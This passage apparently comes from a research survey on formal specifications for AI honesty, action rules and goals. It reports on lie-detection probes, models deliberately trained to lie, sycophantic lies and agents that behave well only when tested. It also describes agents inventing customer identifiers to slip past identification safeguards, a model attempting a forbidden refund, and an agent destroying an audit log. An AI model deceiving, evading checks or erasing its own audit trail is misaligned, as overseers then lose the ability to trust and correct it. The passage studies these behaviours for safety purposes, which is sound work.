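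| Facts, including true answers that break an instruction | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last row is a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. They designed its training data to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score on obedience is unsurprising, but its improvement on the characters is evidence that confusing the two had caused some of the failures. They expect other confusions remain. On the newer model Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

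The test counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, which is close to MASK's definition, and excludes questions that the assistant gets wrong. On the remaining questions, the assistant's belief always matches the truth. The test therefore can't separate truthfulness from honesty, because a probe that tracks truth would score as well as one that tracks belief.

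Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, include cases where belief and truth can differ. They asked a model science and mathematics questions, took its first answer as its belief, and asked again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred another option. They counted a switch to the expert's option as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on facts, definitions, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on one another's examples but scored only about 0.55 on these lies. The probes also failed when a prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so that the user expected false statements.

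A probe trained on all the kinds of example together did well on every kind, so the hidden values contain the information. However, when Ying and colleagues changed the hidden values along directions that worked for every kind, the model's answers became slightly worse, while changes along directions specific to one kind of truth had the intended effect. The general signal may therefore play no part in producing the answers, in which case it fails Evans and colleagues' second criterion for a belief.

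Smaller changes also affect how well probes work. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier work in which linear probes often failed on negated sentences, such as "The sky is not blue". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examines how failures of probes trained on a single task vary with the layer, the instructions and task difficulty.

The most direct test of belief is *Did you lie?* by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the AI Security Institute. They point out that researchers often train models to lie without checking that the models believe the opposite of what they say. They built 13 models whose hidden beliefs show up in their written reasoning and carry over to other tasks. In tests on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. Every detector that relied on hidden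 values or output probabilities did much worse on the 13 specially trained models. A judge that read the model's reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing would give 0.5), partly because the researchers chose beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

### Which notions of honesty have formulas

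The table groups the notions of honesty by what fills the blank in the formula. A black-box language can include a judge or fact-checker in its formulas as an additional function.

| Notion | What fills the gap | In a black-box language |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness about sums | A calculation | Definable, with no stand-in |
| Truthfulness in general | A fact-checking model | Can be written with a stand-in |
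| Honesty as agreement with neutral answers | A list of neutral questions and a judge | Can be written with a stand-in |
| Honesty as agreement with a probe | A classifier of hidden values | Undefinable, but VNN-LIB 2.0 can express it |
| Honesty as agreement with internal beliefs | No agreed rule | Undefinable if networks with the same function can differ in belief |

The proof that internal beliefs are undefinable no longer applies when a specification can refer to the network's weights, but we still lack a formula for those beliefs, because the specification's author doesn't know which neurons it should mention. The full modal definition of lying also needs a rule for what a network intends, which is missing too. MASK takes the intention from its scenarios. The probe query leaves intention out, so a model that recites a false line in a play at the user's request would violate the query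 without deceiving anyone.

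## Constraints on actions and on goals

An intention to deceive is one kind of goal, and developers would like to rule out others. A ban on a goal is easy to confuse with two different requirements: that an agent never takes a certain action, and that it never brings about a certain outcome. Take an agent that manages a company's files, one of which is an audit log of the agent's own activity:

- Action: the agent never calls the delete tool on the log.
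- Outcome: the agent never causes the loss of the log.
- Goal: the agent never tries to get rid of the log.

An agent can destroy the log without using the delete tool, by overwriting the log with an empty file. It can also destroy the log by accident, for example by filling the disk. An agent whose goal is to destroy the log may fail because it lacks permission.

A formula that constrains an agent's actions only needs to refer to the names and order of its tool calls. To constrain the outcome, it also needs a description of how those calls change the world. To constrain the goal, it has to describe what the agent would do in other situations, or what happens inside its network.

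### Rules that react to an action

An AI agent acts through tools, programs that look up an order, send money or run code. The language model writes a tool call such as get_order_details(order_id = "W8855135"), and ordinary software carries it out. Because the call has an exact name and arguments, a rule can refer to it without a stand-in predicate. The software can also check the rule before running the call.

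AgentSpec is a language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, give this rule for an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent is about to send money to someone outside the family, the software asks the user to approve the transfer. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a prepared action or make the language model reconsider. The conditions are Python functions, so the language doesn't specify how `is_to_family_member` works. In a rule about pouring for a household robot, the function checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants.

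Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of the programs. About two thirds of the other 89 came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. In a second test, the rules stopped a household robot from carrying out any hazardous tasks, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 59% to 54%. A self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight traffic scenarios.

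The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results are little evidence of how well such rules catch dangers that nobody has listed. In another experiment, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules after seeing a tenth of the coding examples. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the rest, which came from the same categories.

### Rules about order

Many policies concern the order of actions. A shop's agent, for example, must identify the customer before it looks up an order. Temporal logic can express this because it adds operators for time to ordinary logic:

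- □p: p holds now and at every later step.
- ◇p: p holds now or at some later step.
- ○p: p holds at the next step.
- p U q: q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it.

With "identify" and "look" for the two actions, the shop's rule is

□¬look ∨ (¬look U identify)

where ∨ means "or". Either the agent never looks up an order, or it identifies the customer first. The trace "identify, look, refund" satisfies the formula, and "look, identify, refund" breaks it at the first step.

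The formula would still let the agent identify Anna and then look up Ben's order, because "identify" and "look" carry no data. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a language, Agent-C, whose rules can compare the arguments and results of different calls. One of their examples requires an agent to open a file before reading it:

Before(read(file = f₁), True, open(file = f₂), f₁ == f₂)

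Agent-C translates this into a first-order formula about the steps t of the trace:

∀t: read at t ⇒ ∃t′ < t: open at t′ and file(t′) = file(t)

This formula has alternating quantifiers, which compilers for network verifiers reject. They cause little trouble here because they range over the steps of a short record instead of all possible inputs. The shop's full rule also requires that the identification succeeded and that the order belongs to that customer, which the software checks in the shop's database.

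Before each call, Agent-C uses a solver to check whether the trace could still satisfy every rule with that call added. If not, it discards the call and has the model write another. Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and added 17 retail scenarios in which the customer wants something forbidden. In one, a customer demands a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to process that refund although its instructions ruled it out.

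| Model (retail tasks) | Followed all rules without Agent-C | Completed the task within the rules, without → with Agent-C | Did the harmful task without Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 38% | 26% → 53% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 77% → 80% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 71% → 74% | 4% |

With Agent-C, every model followed all the rules and none completed a harmful task. The method guarantees perfect compliance because the software blocks every call that would break a rule. The rise in the number of completed tasks is more informative, because blocking alone could easily have lowered that number.

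The guarantee does not ensure that an agent takes actions required later. For example, an agent may be required to close every file it opens. No single call breaks this rule, but the agent can stop with a file still open. Agent-C can then only record that the trace ended in an error.

### Checking the plan first

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, November 2026) deals with later duties by checking a whole plan before the agent calls any tool. The plan is a flowchart whose steps are tool calls and whose branches depend on the results of those calls. Dafny, an automated program verifier, tries to prove that every path through the flowchart obeys the policy.

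Suppose an airline allows a cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, and only if the passenger has not yet flown any part of the trip. A model proposes this plan: look up the reservation, calculate the hours since booking, and cancel if there are at most 24. The policy contains the rule

∀c ∃c′: c′ comes before c, concerns the same reservation and returns "true"

where c ranges over cancellations and c′ over checks that no flight has been flown. The plan has a path to the cancellation without such a check, so Soteria rejects it and asks the model to repair it. Soteria can check later duties in the same way. If an agent must read a file back after writing it, every path that ends in success has to contain the reading step.

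With Soteria, agents based on four models broke none of the formalised rules on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks within the rules, compared with 52% without a safeguard and 56% with AgentSpec. Besides verifying plans, Soteria checks each call as the agent makes it, because an agent can depart from its plan and some plans are only partly verified. When the researchers switched off these checks, GPT-5.4-mini followed the rules in 80% of the airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 58%.

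He and colleagues spent a few hours per benchmark turning its policy into 24 to 41 formulas, which a language model drafted and they checked by hand. While auditing the results, they still found wrong formulas to correct and missing ones to add. Missing formulas matter because breaking a rule can't count as a violation if nobody formalised it.

AgentSpec, Agent-C and Soteria constrain the whole agent, meaning the language model and the software around it. They place no condition on the network itself, so Agent-C can give the same guarantee for a small Qwen model as for Claude. An agent whose goal is to get rid of the audit log still satisfies a ban on deleting it if the software blocks the call, and the agent can then look for another way to get rid of the log.

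Agents do look for ways around safeguards. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 works, describes a study on τ-bench in which safeguards blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented customer identifiers to get past the identification step. Agent-C and Soteria did much better on similar tasks, probably in part because they steer the model towards a permitted call instead of only blocking the forbidden one.

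### Outcomes need a model of the world

A requirement about outcomes covers every route to the forbidden result. In its simplest form it is

∀s₀ ∀t ≤ T: not O(sₜ), where sₜ₊₁ = next(sₜ, f(sₜ))

Here s₀ is the starting state, f(s) is the action the agent takes in state s, and O marks the states that must not occur. A rule about actions has no equivalent of the function "next" or the time limit T.

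Four equations defined "next" for the car in a crosswind, and a step-by-step proof covered every t, with no upper limit. A definition of "next" for the agent with the audit log would have to describe the file system and every program the agent can start. Rules about actions don't need this definition, but they can miss cases. For example, an AgentSpec condition can search an agent's code for the deletion command `rm`, but a Python program can delete or overwrite files in many other ways.

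The time limit is also hard to choose. An e-mail sent today can cause a loss in ten years, so a short limit misses delayed harm, while a long one requires a model that stays accurate for years. If a faulty disk would have destroyed the log anyway, the agent arguably did not bring about the loss. To capture this, the formula has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

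Some requirements concern only what remains possible. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, discuss the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent never has to go back, so its trace doesn't show whether it could have. The temporal logic used for the shop describes a single trace and can't express the instruction. Computation tree logic, which describes all possible continuations, can:

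AG EF start

AG means "at every step of every possible path", and EF means "some path from here leads to".

Researchers in automated planning write models of the world in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL model describes each action by what must be true beforehand and what the action changes. For example, "pour" might require the robot to be holding a full mug, and its effect might be that the target gets wet. A separate file describes the starting state and the desired end state.

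Language models can write these files from a description in English, but the files often describe a different problem. Dantas and colleagues report figures from Planetarium, a benchmark that compares each file with a correct one. Without examples or extra training, GPT-4o wrote files with valid syntax 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its files described the right problem. About three quarters of the files that a planning program would accept were therefore wrong. The best specially trained model described the right problem 34.2% of the time. If a file describes the wrong problem, a verifier can correctly report that a plan is safe in that problem even though the plan is dangerous in the real one.

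GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models probably do better. In a test by Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C rules that worked as well as the handwritten ones, although they contained some unnecessary checks. The test used only one policy and one agent, and rules about the order of calls are simpler than a model of the world. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the nine main claims in their survey the lowest certainty rating. They add that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, which keeps T small.

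### Goals as reward functions

In reinforcement learning, developers state a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number, the reward, to every step. Training adjusts the agent to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A reward function is Markov if the reward depends only on the current step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that Markov reward functions cannot express some tasks.

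Here is a task of the kind they describe. A robot walks back and forth between two rooms and lights either a red or a blue lamp on each visit. It should use a different colour in each room, and it doesn't matter which room gets which. A Markov reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each colour in each room. A strategy that fixes a colour for each room earns a weighted sum of two of these numbers, and the weights are the same for every strategy. Therefore

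value(red, blue) + value(blue, red) = value(red, red) + value(blue, blue)

because each side contains all four numbers once. If both acceptable strategies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No choice of numbers can achieve this, just as rules for individual guests couldn't prevent two of them from sharing a birthday.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which two strategies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Both earn the same reward, so no reward function can favour one over the other.

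A language that can refer to consecutive steps solves the lamp problem. In temporal logic, the task is

□(red ⇒ ○blue) ∧ □(blue ⇒ ○red)

A reward function with a memory for the last colour would also work. In a world without chance, temporal logic can't rank three fixed strategies as good, better and best, because a formula is either true or false of a trace. Rewards can do this easily. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating objectives. They prove that temporal logic, rewards with memory and three other formalisms can each express a task that the other four can't. Some formalisms can express everything that those below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical for training in general.

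Skalse and Abate show that, except in degenerate cases, no Markov reward ranks strategies by strict priority, as in "be as safe as possible, and be fast only where this does not reduce safety". A single Markov reward can combine safety and speed only as a weighted sum, and with any fixed weights, a large enough gain in speed outweighs a small enough loss of safety.

The other result concerns requirements about what is possible, such as being able to return to the start. For any given environment, some reward function expresses the requirement, for example by penalising every state from which there is no way back. But someone has to find those states first, and they can change when the environment does, for example when a door is locked. A single reward function works in all environments only if the requirement doesn't really depend on the environment.

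These limits concern the ranking of strategies. A designer who knows the exact strategy an agent should follow can make it optimal by giving a reward of 1 for each action the strategy prescribes and 0 for any other. The ranking still matters in practice because training rarely finds the best strategy, so the reward has to distinguish between imperfect ones.

### What it means for a network to have a goal

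A trained network may pursue a different goal from the one developers encoded in its reward function. A specification that forbids a goal therefore needs a test for whether the network has that goal.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) bases its test on how well a reward function describes the agent's behaviour. The test compares two ways of choosing a strategy at random, one more goal-directed than the other. The score is the probability of the agent's strategy under the more goal-directed method, divided by its probability under the other.

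Suppose a robot lives in a building with two rooms, A and B. Its network presses button 1 in A and button 2 in B. Button 1 keeps the robot where it is, and button 2 takes it to the other room, so the robot always ends up staying in A. For the goal-directed method, we can give each room a random value and choose the best strategy for those values. A is worth more half the time, and then the robot's strategy is the best. The other method picks one of the four possible strategies with equal probability, so the robot's score is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. A robot that stays in whichever room it starts in would score 0, because no pair of different values makes that strategy the best.

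Now we move the robot to a second building, where the wires in room B are swapped. Button 2 now keeps the robot in B, so it stays wherever it starts and its score falls to 0. The network and its function haven't changed, so on this definition, whether the network has a goal depends on the environment as well as the function.

Two other definitions need more than the function. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) starts from a diagram of causes and effects among variables, such as where the cheese is, which way a mouse runs and whether it gets the cheese. It measures how much one variable behaves like a decision made for the sake of another. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses similar diagrams to define intention. An agent can intend an outcome only if its decision influences the outcome and the outcome influences what the agent values.

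This condition separates goals from side effects. Suppose an agent deletes the audit log, which frees disk space and also destroys evidence. If the agent only wants disk space, losing the evidence is a side effect. The deletion alone doesn't show which effect the agent wanted. Offering it a larger file to delete instead would help, because an agent that only wants space has no reason to prefer the log.

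Other researchers look inside the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines an agent that has to reach a target square on a grid. Probes of the agent's internal activations recovered a rough map of where the agent and the target were, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. The paper concludes that behavioural tests are not enough to characterise how agents represent and pursue their objectives, and notes that there is no established method for attributing goals.

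If a goal is an internal state that can differ between networks with the same function, no black-box language can define "has goal G", just as none can define internal beliefs. This is a smaller problem for a ban on harmful behaviour, because two networks with the same function take the same actions in every situation. The difference in goals could still matter if developers train both networks further, since their functions may then change in different ways. Internal values are also useful as evidence of how an agent would act, because nobody can observe it in every situation.

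### Forbidding a goal

If goals are patterns of behaviour in an environment, a black-box formula can describe some of them. The two-room robot pursues room A if

∀r: next(r, f(r)) = A

where r ranges over the rooms. A ban on the goal would be the negation, "there is a room from which the robot doesn't go to A or stay there". In a building with a thousand rooms, a robot that heads for A from 999 of them satisfies this ban. The opposite approach is to forbid every step towards A, but then the robot can't pass through A on an innocent errand.

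A useful ban therefore needs a threshold, such as a maximum score or a maximum share of situations in which the agent heads for A. For a small building, a formula can express this share by counting rooms, but first-order languages that describe only the network's function can't in general express it over a continuous range of inputs.

### Situations that nobody has tested

One could argue that formulas can't capture goals because an agent's real goal shows only in situations nobody has tried. Suppose that in every training building, the charger and the heater are in the same room. If a robot always goes to that room, its goal might be electricity or warmth, and nobody can tell which by observing it in training.

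But a formula isn't limited to the training buildings. If the network's input x includes the positions of the charger and the heater, an author can write

∀x: charger and heater are in different rooms ⇒ the robot moves towards the charger

The quantifier "for all x" covers every arrangement, including those nobody has built. If the robot's actual goal is warmth, a verifier that can handle the network will find a counterexample. It will also find one for an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test, because "for all x" includes the inputs the agent would receive in real use.

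The robot is an easy case because the two positions are numbers in its input and "moves towards" is simple geometry. A formula over all inputs would also cover the inputs from the hacking incident that METR investigated. But forbidding what the agents did there would require a predicate for "outside the intended scope" and a model of what each command does to the computers under attack. For the predicate, the available tools offer only a language model's judgement.
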